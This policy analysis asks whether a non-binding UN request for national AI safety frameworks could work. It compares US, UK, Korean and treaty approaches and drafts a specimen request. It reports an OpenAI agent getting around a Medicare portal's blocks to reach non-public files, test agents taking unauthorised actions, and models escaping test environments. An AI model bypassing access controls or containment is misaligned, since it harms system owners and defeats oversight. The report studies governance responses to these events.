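The standards committee presented the first version of the framework as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government had announced in 2023. The framework is also consistent with an international commitment, the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed shortly after announcing the initiative, but Beijing described the framework as following from Chinese policy.

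#### The United States

The United States has no general federal AI law. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

US states have filled part of the gap. A 2025 California law requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's law on frontier models takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws can apply to companies based elsewhere that want to operate in these states, which are two of the country's largest markets.

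On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. AP reported that they agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and the government can't enforce it in court. It assigns the companies tasks that outsiders can check, but it covers only those six firms and includes no plan for how the government would respond to a serious incident.

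None of this was a response to a UN request. General Assembly resolutions address national governments, not state legislatures, and the accord came from talks between the White House and companies. At the Seoul summit, several developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and California later made this a legal duty. The summit may have had some indirect influence, though this is an inference from the similarity between the promise and the law.

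#### The United Kingdom

The British government asks existing regulators to apply five principles, the first of which covers safety, security and robustness. Schwab and colleagues found 16 relevant British documents, but only two were binding, and each applied to a single sector.

Britain's main strength is its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 the institute disclosed 19 cases in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people during ten test runs. But it has no legal mandate, tests only the models that companies choose to submit, and can't order a developer to change one. The British government helped start the international process at Bletchley, so its policy influenced the early requests more than the reverse.

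#### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act distinguishes "high-impact" AI, which is used in sensitive fields such as health care and can be any size, from "high-performance" AI, which is defined partly by a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers of systems above that threshold must assess and manage risks throughout the system's life.

The South Korean and Californian thresholds are ten times the EU's. The EU would presume that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations posed systemic risk, but the model would fall below the other two thresholds. Computation is also an imperfect measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

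The South Korean law has no channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Voluntary guidelines call for banks and other financial companies to report such incidents to their supervisor. In mid-2026, officials were consulting on a further notice, covering high-performance AI, that may fill part of this gap.

South Korea's parliament passed the law in December 2024, seven months after the country co-hosted the Seoul summit, where ministers agreed to work on risk thresholds. The summit may have helped, but lawmakers had been debating AI bills for years. The figure of 10^26 had appeared in President Biden's 2023 order, so its source is more likely American than international.

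#### AI safety institutes

The clearest response to an international text was a new kind of institution rather than a written plan. Canada and South Korea each opened an AI safety institute in November 2024, six months after leaders at the Seoul summit supported the idea, and other governments followed. Britain, the United States and Japan already had institutes, so the later governments may have been copying them as much as responding to the leaders' statement.

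Schwab and colleagues found safety or evaluation institutes in ten of the countries they studied. None of these institutes can enforce anything, and the Seoul leaders did not ask governments to give such institutes power over developers.

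## Would a non-binding request work for AI safety, or is a treaty needed?

A non-binding request for national AI safety frameworks could help most countries prepare for harm from AI systems built elsewhere, but it would probably do little to restrain the companies that build the most capable systems. Only a few governments can restrain those companies directly, and they are unlikely to do so just because the UN encourages them. A treaty could bind those governments in principle, but the United States rejects global governance of AI. No global body has yet made such a request, so these conclusions are inferences, mostly from how AI differs from fishing.

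### How AI differs from fishing

Frontier AI development is far more concentrated than shark fishing, with the United States and China holding 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. A treaty on frontier development would therefore need far fewer members than one on fishing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of recent proposals, concludes that such a treaty would need the United States and China to be effective. Because frontier development is so concentrated, a request to all UN members is a poor way to influence it.

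The use of AI is much less concentrated than its development. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that running a trained model takes far less computing power than building one, so firms and governments almost anywhere can use the most advanced systems. A request to every state makes more sense for the risks of this wider use.

Countries that host frontier AI developers also have more to lose by acting alone than countries that don't. A government that limits its fleet's catch of a migratory shark may leave more sharks for other fleets. A government that slows its own AI developers has a similar worry about foreign rivals, and Trager and colleagues warn that such competition can push firms and states into taking greater risks. Each host government therefore has reason to want a firm commitment from the others, which a request can't provide.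 But a country without frontier developers gives up very little by appointing an office to handle AI incidents, so it can act without a promise from anyone else.

Fishing is hard to observe because it happens far from shore and crews can throw dead sharks overboard. Frontier AI is easier to observe in one respect, because training a large model requires many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Scholefield and colleagues describe several ways to find this equipment, including satellite images, infrared cameras, customs records and reports from cloud computing companies. They consider customs and financial records the most feasible method and tracking devices built into chips the least feasible.

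An inspector who finds a data centre still can't see whether the model inside it is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute has said its own tests can't certify that a model is safe. Governments could therefore check a limit on computing power more easily than they can check many fishing rules, but they would struggle to check a general duty to develop AI safely. This favours a treaty only if it limits something inspectors can count.

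Outsiders have less leverage over the most important AI states than over many fishing states. The EU can block imports of fish from badly controlled fleets, and its AI Act keeps non-compliant AI systems off its market. A few countries also control the supply of advanced chips. But the United States holds much of this leverage itself. The kind of European warning that changed fishing controls elsewhere would probably have less effect on the US government. The EU has more influence over American companies that want to sell in Europe.

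### Twelve doublings in one review cycle

AI also changes much faster than a fish stock. FAO asked states to review their shark plans at least every four years. A stock that shrinks by 5 percent a year loses about 19 percent in that time, which is serious, but officials would still recognise the problem described in their plan.

One common measure of AI progress is the length of task a system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated that this length doubles every 4.2 months at an 80 percent success rate. Anthropic, a frontier developer, gave a figure of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). If it doubles every four months, the length would grow by a factor of 4,096 in the four years between reviews.

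| Time between reviews | Growth if the length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 8 times |
| 4 years | 4,096 times | 64 times |

Suppose a government writes its framework when AI systems can reliably complete one-hour tasks. If the faster trend continued, by the first review they could complete tasks that would take a person about 4,100 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and task length is only a rough guide to how dangerous a system is. But even at half the speed, systems would by then be able to complete tasks that take more than a week and a half of full-time work.

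The actual delay could be longer, since the typical shark plan was ten years old in 2022. An AI safety framework that old would be almost useless for deciding which models to test, although its list of who must respond to an incident might still be correct.

AI changes quickly, which counts against any slow procedure. A non-binding text is usually easier to revise than a treaty, but a treaty can leave its technical details to a body that updates them. One proposed treaty reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would have its members meet at least once a year to review the limit on computing power. Other researchers want to revise such limits as often as every couple of months.

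### Would a request change anything in the countries that build frontier AI?

A request to governments that host frontier developers matters only if it leads them to do something they wouldn't have done anyway. Earlier international texts seem to have had little such effect on China or the United States.

China could comply with a UN request without changing anything, by submitting its existing AI Safety Governance Framework. The American government could cite the White House's voluntary accord with six companies, or ignore the request. The request could therefore have no effect on developers in the two countries with most of the world's AI computing power, whether or not their governments responded.

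A request might still expose specific gaps. For example, the White House accord doesn't specify how the government would respond to a serious AI incident. If the UN asked for that information, American campaigners and members of Congress could ask why it was missing. Similar domestic pressure helped turn a voluntary German target on human rights into a law. The effect would be modest and would depend on politicians caring about the gap more than they resent the UN for pointing it out.

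### The OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

A country without frontier developers, such as Australia, has different problems. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can browse websites and act by itself, was researching public spending on medicine when it went to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

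OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The company had found the incident while reviewing its models' behaviour, and it emailed the notice to a general public address at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, according to the Turkish newspaper report *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi* in Dünya. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an investigation into why Australia's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

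The damage was small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and checks on three other government websites found only normal access to public information. By comparison, an ordinary data breach in 2022 at Medibank, an Australian health insurer, exposed the data of about 9.7 million people. The Medicare case is worrying because the government depended on a foreign company to discover the problem and report it.

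Australia can fix some of this without an international agreement. It could give companies a known contact for AI incidents, require those that offer services in Australia to report incidents within a few days, and improve its own detection. The government has already asked officials to move the data from the ageing portal to a better-protected platform. It has also set up a taskforce, which includes the country's cyber intelligence agency and its AI Safety Institute, to review whether its procedures suit such incidents. But Australia can't decide how OpenAI trains or tests its models in the United States.

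This was partly an ordinary computer security problem, since a human hacker might have got around the same blocks and a better-protected portal would have stopped both. But normal reporting rules can miss such a case. A rule about leaked personal data would not have covered it if the agent saw no patient records, and a rule limited to serious AI incidents might have excluded something so minor. Governments need to decide in advance whether they want reports of AI agents that break into public systems and do little harm. They have good reason to want them, because the next agent might find something more valuable.

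The case also shows that having an institution isn't enough, since Australia had an AI Safety Institute and still learned of the breach late. The public learned of it two weeks after the government did. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra. A request for a national framework would help a country like Australia if it got officials to agree on these procedures before an incident, but a framework that only promised to "promote safe AI" would have made no difference in June.

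### Should soft law come first?

Wallach and colleagues would prefer a treaty but argue that the world can't wait for one. They propose five parts of an international system for governing AI:

1. A neutral technical body would track which laws, standards and practices are gaining the most acceptance around the world.
2. Another body would promote compliance with global standards and have limited powers to enforce them.
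3. Organisations would get a set of tools for certifying that they meet the standards.
4. Developers would keep building technical tools for auditing AI systems and reducing risks.
5. A global observatory would collect evidence about AI and explain it to policymakers.

They think only the second part requires a treaty. States could build the other four now and connect them to a treaty later. The UN's scientific panel already does some of the observatory's work. Wallach and colleagues noted that no comprehensive international register of AI incidents existed. Australia could have learned from such a register what AI agents were doing elsewhere, but only if companies had reported those incidents promptly.

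The experience with drug-resistant infections supports part of this argument, since nearly every country wrote a plan without a treaty, though few funded it in their national budgets. In AI, soft law can start the work sooner, but it leaves the hardest problem for later, because the part that could restrain a developer whose government doesn't want to restrain it is the part that Wallach and colleagues leave for a treaty.

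### The promise and delay of framework conventions

A framework convention is a treaty that states make in two stages. They first accept general duties and set up regular meetings, then add detailed agreements, usually called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that this may be the most workable kind of treaty for AI. States that disagree about the details can still join, and they can wait to write specific rules until they understand the technology better. If they wrote one detailed treaty now, they might be stuck with it for decades, because treaties are hard to amend.

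The second stage can take very long, however. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The first two protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The Montreal Protocol was an exception, taking effect only about four months after the ozone convention. If the first detailed rules on AI took ten years, as in the faster biodiversity case, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would double 30 times before then on the current trend. That extrapolation is far too long to take literally, but ten years is still a long time to wait for rules on AI.

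Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. States would accept detailed duties from the start on subjects where they already agree, commit to a schedule for protocols, and let an international institution check compliance immediately. The treaty would also reward members, for instance with access to markets or the benefits of AI.

These changes would improve the treaty but make it harder to negotiate. Villalobos and Maas cite the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI as evidence that states agree on safety. But the Assembly asked little of states in those resolutions, and a government that supports "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in principle may still refuse inspections.

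### What the first binding AI treaty has added

One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

By 23 October 2026 the Council of Europe's AI convention had 21 signatories, including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Signing alone doesn't oblige a state to carry out the treaty. The convention takes effect after five states, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it, according to Wahl's *Anniversary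 of CoE's AI Convention*. After more than two years it was still at least four ratifications short.

The convention will leave large gaps even when it takes effect. Villalobos and Maas criticise it for exempting national security, defence and work on AI systems before their release. Much of the danger from frontier AI could arise in these areas. Villalobos and Maas also say most of the convention's duties repeat existing international rules.

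They list private companies among the exceptions, but each party must still address the risks from these companies, though it can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main duties to them, while Ukraine has said it will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will use its AI Act, which it passed before the convention opened for signature. The EU's ratification, the only one so far, has therefore probably added few new duties for companies.

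The convention may matter more in countries without such a law. Albania, Uruguay or another signatory might pass new rules to ratify it, and a later government would find those rules harder to abandon than a voluntary plan. But this hasn't happened yet on any scale. The convention also shows that governments accept binding texts much more slowly than non-binding ones, even when the binding text has many exceptions. By comparison, almost 90 countries and organisations endorsed the non-binding New Delhi declaration.

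### A treaty that could stop a model's development

Scholefield and colleagues want a much stricter treaty, aimed at the most capable models, whether companies or armed forces develop them. It would work as follows:

1. AI safety institutes would set a threshold for the computing power used in training, and revise it when necessary.
2. The institutes or other public bodies would test models above the threshold during development, with access to their inner workings.
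3. Auditors would check each developer's security and risk management.
4. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make sure that development paused.
5. Governments would verify compliance by tracking chips, cloud computing and data centres. International inspectors might help, partly to reduce suspicion between states.

This proposal addresses frontier development most directly, but it relies on knowledge that researchers don't yet have. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range.

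Researchers also disagree about what test results mean. Luca Righetti argues that a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He wants tests realistic enough to convince policymakers that a danger exists. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil instead want developers to prove their models are safe, but they admit that developers can't yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. An institute that ordered a pause would have to defend its decision despite this uncertainty.

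The treaty would also give safety institutes authority they don't have today. The American and Chinese governments would both have to accept this, and neither has shown any sign of doing so.

Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond only after AI has caused concrete harm. They recommend starting with security audits, reporting by cloud companies and procedures for reporting incidents. A government can introduce these by itself, so even supporters of a strict treaty recommend first steps that would fit in a national AI safety framework. They and supporters of a non-binding request disagree more about whether such steps would be enough than about which to take first.

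### Using trade to enforce standards

Trager and colleagues propose using trade to enforce AI standards. A new international organisation would certify countries whose regulators met minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse imports produced using AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. Each country would have to enforce these limits to keep its own certificate, so a government that made an exception for a friendly country would risk losing access to certified countries' markets.

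The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines and publishes the results, but it leaves punishment to national regulators. If the American regulator finds that a country doesn't meet international standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Similarly, ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that don't meet shipping standards.

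The reforms that followed the EU's warning cards for illegal fishing suggest that this kind of pressure can work. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*. As the title suggests, making a commitment binding is often not enough, but the study found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to succeed.

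The scheme has two weaknesses for AI. Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI countries already regulate their developers, but the United States has no general federal AI law for anyone to certify. If other countries refused it a certificate, they would have to give up goods made with American AI, and they might lose access to American chips in retaliation. The rule would also be hard for customs officers to apply, because they can recognise a shark fin but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified AI system to design a car part.

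A smaller group of countries could start the scheme, as Trager and colleagues suggest. The United States might accept a club it helped design, made up of friendly countries. China would then probably stay out, and the club would not solve the problem of competition between the United States and China.

### The case against global governance

The American government rejects global governance of AI altogether, partly because authoritarian states might influence the bodies in charge. An international inspector could also learn trade or military secrets. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, to discover technological secrets. They would therefore let each country's own regulator deal with its companies.

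These are serious objections to a treaty with foreign inspectors, but much weaker ones to a request for national frameworks, which would let each government write its own plan, choose its own measures and decide what to publish. The United States might still object to a UN body reviewing the plans, or fear that the request would lead to a treaty.

The American position also offers little to countries like Australia. If no international body has a role and Washington doesn't require its developers to warn foreign governments, those countries depend on the companies' goodwill or on their own laws, which can require reports from companies that sell to them. A large market such as the EU can do this much more effectively than a small country, because a company may prefer to leave a small market rather than comply.

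### Do non-binding requests delay binding rules?

Some people object that a request for national plans lets governments look active while avoiding real obligations, and there are good reasons for concern. Villalobos and Maas warn that states may treat vague duties as the most they have to do, and cite research that attributes slow cuts in emissions partly to the climate convention's lack of concrete obligations. The convention is a treaty, but the same could easily happen with a request. Germany gave its companies about four years to meet a voluntary human rights target before it passed a law. FAO's members have asked for plans on four subjects but have made a binding treaty on only one of them.

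Even when soft law leads to binding rules, the process can take a long time. States adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. They turned its principles into two treaties only in 1966, and those took effect ten years later.

On the other hand, requests have often coexisted with binding rules or helped produce them. The treaty on illegal fishing built on FAO's voluntary plan, and the request for plans on business and human rights didn't stop states from starting treaty talks. California made developers' safety frameworks compulsory after several companies had promised to write them.

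No study has directly tested whether requests for national plans delay binding rules. Researchers would need to compare similar problems with and without a request, but governments may choose requests where they are least willing to accept a treaty. A long wait for binding rules after a request could then result from that reluctance rather than from the request.

For frontier AI, a request can delay a treaty only if states would otherwise agree to one. With the United States opposed, they probably wouldn't at present, so a request would do little to delay one. The greater risk is that a minister could point to a new national framework as a reason not to pass a domestic law, perhaps for years. A measurable target with a date, like Germany's, would make that harder.

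## How could such a request be worded and followed up?

A request for national AI safety frameworks would work best if its drafters named the states that should write them, listed contents that outsiders can check, and had governments review each other's frameworks in public. Each feature addresses a failure of earlier requests on fisheries or health, but also gives some governments a reason to oppose the request.

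### Published proposals

No published proposal seems to call for exactly this kind of request. Many writers prefer a new organisation, and the literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for one. But several authors have proposed parts of such a request.

Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, makes the closest proposal to such a request in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026). Governments would make voluntary commitments on AI, update them regularly and let others measure their progress. She values the flexibility and broad membership of the Paris climate agreement, but argues that countries that distrust each other also need testing and verification, as in nuclear control. Her agreement would go well beyond a request, because it would include mandatory incident reporting and political bodies that could impose consequences.

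Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out the weakness of that model. Letting each country set its own climate target probably attracted more members than the Kyoto Protocol's negotiated targets, but it also let governments promise very little. Governments may also avoid criticising one another for fear of drawing attention to their own shortcomings, which would weaken any system of peer review.

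Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, want governments to negotiate a UN roadmap with six annexes. One annex would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with risk categories and disclosure thresholds. They argue that only the UN includes every government, and that existing international initiatives on AI governance leave out 118 countries. Governments could use the common framework to decide what to test for, but Camelli and de Mooij don't propose that each state write its own plan.

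In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of significant security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough, after several AI models had escaped poorly isolated test environments.

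CCG, an Indian research centre, and GNI, a digital rights coalition, asked the UN Dialogue to consider shared frameworks for incident reporting and risk assessment (CCG and GNI, 2026). They want "AI safety" to go beyond frontier dangers such as nuclear and biological weapons, and to prioritise cybersecurity, human rights and democracy.

The most detailed advice on wording comes from fisheries. Gilman and colleagues recommend that FAO state how much shark catch warrants a national plan, for example as a share of the world's catch. Countries with little data could use simpler criteria, such as whether their boats use especially harmful gear. None of the 55 shark plans gives a figure for the accidental catch that led the government to adopt the plan.

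The sample request below combines these ideas with lessons from earlier requests. Nobody has proposed it in this form. Its wording, thresholds and dates are inferences, as are the judgements about how much support the request would lose by including each clause.

### Which states should write a framework?

> **1.** Every state that hosts a frontier AI developer should adopt a full national AI safety framework, and every other state should adopt a basic one. A state hosts a frontier AI developer if a company based there, or a data centre on its territory, has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or a model that performs as well as such a model on published tests. A regional framework counts for its members on the subjects it covers.

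The FAO let each government judge whether it needed a shark plan, and many never made the assessment. With an objective trigger, a government can't avoid the request by skipping the assessment, and outsiders can tell which states are late. The sentence on regional frameworks would settle in advance disputes like the one over whether the EU's shark plan counts for Spain.

The 10^26 figure is already familiar from laws in California and South Korea, and outsiders can roughly estimate from a company's chip count whether it could reach that threshold. If an advanced AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, a company with 10,000 such chips would need about 289 days to reach it, and one with 100,000 would need about 29. A state without a data centre of roughly this size is unlikely to host such training.

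But computation alone would miss some capable developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to pretrain its V3 model in 2024, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. At the same assumed speed, that is about 4 × 10^24 operations, or one twenty-fifth of the threshold. Yet by mid-2026 independent assessments put the leading Chinese systems only about three to eight months behind the best closed American models. The specimen therefore also covers models with comparable performance on published tests, although governments would probably argue over which tests to use.

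The trigger also has to be public. Since June 2026 the American government has had its own process for designating "covered frontier models", but the process is classified (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*), so other governments couldn't use it to tell whether the United States had a duty under the request.

An objective trigger would lose more support than letting each state judge its own need, because everyone would know that the stricter half of the request was aimed mainly at the United States and China. The lighter version should win back some of that support from other countries. According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker at the Geneva Dialogue wanted countries to agree on a practical minimum in areas such as testing and incident reporting, then implement it as their capacity allows. The speaker noted that 5G networks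 cover 70 percent of people in Asia and the Pacific but only 12 percent in Africa. If the request set a single demanding standard, many governments could honestly say they were unable to meet it and do nothing.

### What should a framework contain?

> **2.** A basic framework should name the authority responsible for AI incidents and give a contact that companies can reach at any hour. It should state which incidents companies should report, how soon, and what happens if they don't. It should explain how essential services will respond to an incident, and how the government will pay for the work. A full framework should also state which dangers developers should test for, what result counts as failing, and what the authority will do about a model that fails. Every framework should contain at least one process objective, one impact objective and one outcome objective, each measurable and dated.

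More than nine in ten objectives in the shark plans were too vague to check, partly because governments copied FAO's own vague aims. A request that lists required items makes it harder for governments to fill a plan with general promises.

In fisheries management, Gilman and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance how they will cut fishing if a stock approaches a dangerous level. None of the shark plans contained such a strategy for sharks that fishers catch by accident. An AI authority could set a similar rule for models that fail a test, announcing that it will ask a developer to delay a release if testers get usable weapons instructions in more than a set number of attempts. If officials choose the number only after seeing the results, the developer and its investors will press them to choose a convenient one.

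Suppose a country without frontier developers has so far written only that it will "promote safe AI". It could replace that sentence with three objectives:

| Kind | Objective | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Open an AI incident office and hold a joint exercise with all major hospitals and power companies | 30 June 2029 | Whether the office is open; share of these organisations that took part |
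| Impact | Companies report break-ins by their AI agents within 72 hours of discovering them | 31 December 2029 | Share of reports within 72 hours, with a target of 90 percent |
| Outcome | Fewer government websites let AI agents reach non-public files | 31 December 2030 | Sites that independent testers can break into with AI agents, falling from 20 of 50 in 2028 to 5 of 50 |

The ministry could meet the process objective without making anyone safer. The impact objective would change how companies behave, but the 72 hours start only when a company discovers a break-in. A company that rarely checked its records could therefore comply while its agents' break-ins went unnoticed for months. Only the outcome objective concerns the danger to the public.

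Serious incidents are too rare in any one country for counting them to be a useful measure of outcome, even though it would seem a more direct one. If a country had one every five years on average, the chance of a year without any would be about 82 percent. Halving the risk would raise that chance to only about 90 percent, so a year without incidents would give almost no evidence about whether the government's policy had worked. Reported incidents could also rise simply because companies had started to report them.

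Testing the same 50 websites repeatedly avoids both problems. The testers should use the best agents available each time, because a site that kept out the agents of 2028 may not keep out those of 2030. The government could then improve its defences and still miss its target, but the result would be accurate.

States that host developers would find outcome objectives harder to write, because researchers disagree about what tests of frontier models show. One objective could be a minimum time that independent testers should need to get a newly released model to give dangerous help.

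The clause on required contents would probably lose the request more support than any other clause except the one on peer review. The US order of June 2026 offers developers a voluntary arrangement to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The specimen therefore uses "should" and lets a government rely on voluntary agreements, so the United States could cite its order without passing a law. But the order doesn't directly mention testing, so the American framework would have a visible gap where it should state what counts as failing.

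The narrow list is more useful as a minimum, and states can add to it. A broader list that included human rights and democracy, as CCG and GNI want, might win over some states and campaigners. But other governments would object, and some could fill most of the document with the subjects they found easiest.

### When is it due, and who can see it?

> **3.** Each state should name its contact within six months and adopt its framework within eighteen. States that host frontier developers should revise their frameworks every year, and other states every two years. Existing laws and plans count if the state lists where each required item appears.

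Most states would probably miss the second date, as they did with the shark and drug-resistance plans. The contact is due early so that the request produces something useful even if the rest is late. OpenAI sent its notice about the Medicare breach to a general public address, so even a working emergency number would have helped.

A four-year review like FAO's would be much too slow for AI, and even a yearly one may be too slow, but annual revision is already a lot of work for a ministry. Letting governments use existing documents reduces that work and should lose the request little support. It also lets them relabel old policies, so they have to show where each item appears in those documents.

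> **4.** The secretariat should publish every framework in a register. For each framework, it should list the date of the latest revision and the page where each required item appears, and mark any missing items. It should also identify the states that have sent nothing.

In 2022, FAO's questionnaire gave outsiders no answers from half of FAO's members, and a count of shark plans doesn't show what the plans contain. With this register, a journalist could find out in a few minutes that a country's 60-page framework set no deadline for reporting incidents.

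Governments with many gaps would dislike the register, and some would say that publishing their plans could help attackers. A state could keep operational details secret, such as which power stations it considers most vulnerable, and still publish who is responsible and how soon companies should report. The secretariat would check only whether an item is present, since few governments would let UN staff grade their policies.

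### Which kinds of follow-up work?

A register shows what governments have written but not what they do. The evidence on how to find that out comes from other fields.

**Self-report questionnaires** are easy for states to accept, but states can judge their own work far too favourably, as governments' ratings of their own shark plans suggest. Questionnaires can still keep a subject on the agenda, as the yearly survey on drug resistance seems to have done.

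**Peer review** has better evidence behind it. The OECD's 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials is a treaty, and its members examine one another in rounds. Officials from two other countries question prosecutors, ministries and companies, and the country under review can't block the report.

*Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, by the political scientists Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky (2018), uses surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam to study what happened when a tougher round began in 2010. Managers saw a list of activities and said only how many their company had engaged in. For a random half, the list also included bribery, so the difference between the two groups' averages shows how common bribery was without requiring anyone to admit to it. After 2010, bribery fell among companies from countries in the convention compared with companies from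 other countries.

This evidence is unusually good because it measures what companies did rather than which laws governments passed. But it covers only one host country, and the companies were responding to treaty-backed criminal laws that prosecutors had started enforcing more seriously.

The reviews can also push governments to change their laws. Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2006, and in 2008 the OECD group sharply criticised Britain's outdated bribery laws. Parliament passed a strict new law in 2010, though British reformers had wanted one for years. Peer review has done less for routine enforcement. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International found active enforcement in only two of 47 exporting countries. One was the United States, where President Trump paused enforcement of the foreign bribery law in February 2025. His administration resumed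 it in June with narrower priorities.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a closer parallel because its standards against money laundering are recommendations, not a treaty. Assessors visit each country and judge both its laws and how well they work. FATF then puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list". In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that listed countries adopted laws against terrorist financing faster than others. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that a listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6 percent of its GDP on average.

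Even this much pressure has improved laws more than results. In 2022 FATF reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 percent in 2012, but nearly all the countries it had assessed were still weak at preventing money laundering through banks and other businesses. The grey list also works largely because banks treat it as a warning about risk, and markets are unlikely to react that way to a missing AI safety framework.

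**Scoring by civil society** needs no agreement among governments. In *A Race to the Top?*, Dan Honig and Catherine Weaver (2019) studied a British campaign group's ranking of how openly aid agencies publish their data. They drew on more than 150 interviews and on records from before and after agencies entered the ranking, and found that it influenced agencies mostly because staff cared what other professionals thought, and less through public pressure. AI safety institutes employ specialists who know one another, so a ranking might affect them similarly.

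The usefulness of a country's score depends largely on what is counted. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a checklist that includes whether a country has a national AI safety research institution, dedicated funding and safety papers published since 2024. These items are easy to verify, but a country could satisfy them with a small institute, a modest grant and a few papers. Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, plans to open a public database in spring 2027 and start tracking actions promised at summits. It has invited organisations to document their own progress, so the database will partly rely on self-reporting, which is also a weakness of questionnaires. A separate yearly report is supposed to assess the data independently.

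Governments write plans quickly when funding depends on them. In 2021 the EU offered its members hundreds of billions of euros for pandemic recovery if they submitted national plans, which it asked for by the end of April. By mid-October, 26 of the 27 had submitted one. Funding also gives governments a reason to write plans mainly to satisfy the donor. From 1999 the World Bank and the IMF required poor countries to write poverty reduction strategies to qualify for debt relief. The Bank's own evaluators concluded in 2004 that most countries had focused more on finishing the documents than on improving how they made policy.

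Peer review therefore has the strongest evidence of changing what states do, and funding has the strongest evidence of getting them to write plans. Neither precedent closely matches a non-binding request for AI safety frameworks, because the OECD reviews are based on a treaty and the EU offered far more money than anyone is likely to offer for AI safety.

### Review, help and the response to inaction

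> **5.** Every two years, an independent technical expert and officials from two other states should review each full framework and publish their findings, whether or not the state under review agrees with them. States with basic frameworks should report every year, and reviewers should examine ten of these frameworks a year, chosen at random.

Only 9 of the 55 shark plans were ever assessed. Reviewing all 193 UN members every two years would mean almost 100 reviews a year. The specimen request would require only about 13 a year if, say, six states hosted frontier developers. The other states to be reviewed are chosen by lot, which gives every government some reason to report honestly.

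This clause would lose the most support. The American government rejects UN authority over AI, and neither the United States nor China would want the other's officials inspecting its safety institute. The reviewers would examine the government's work and not the models, which reduces the risk to trade secrets but probably not enough to satisfy either country. A weaker version would let states volunteer for review, and the register would show which ones had. Some states would accept to show that they had nothing to hide, but the states that matter most could decline.

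> **6.** Voluntary contributions should fund help with drafting and training for states that ask for it. Donors should pay the second half of any grant only after the state has held its first incident exercise and included the work in its national budget.

In 2024, no low-income country reported money for its drug-resistance plan in its national budget. Holding back half of the grant gives the finance ministry a reason to get involved before the plan is finished. The poorest countries may need an exemption from the budget condition, which would otherwise exclude them.

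Technical assistance can at least help states start drafting. By April 2025, assistance from the African Union had enabled 22 member states to begin drafting national texts in line with the Union's AI strategy, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

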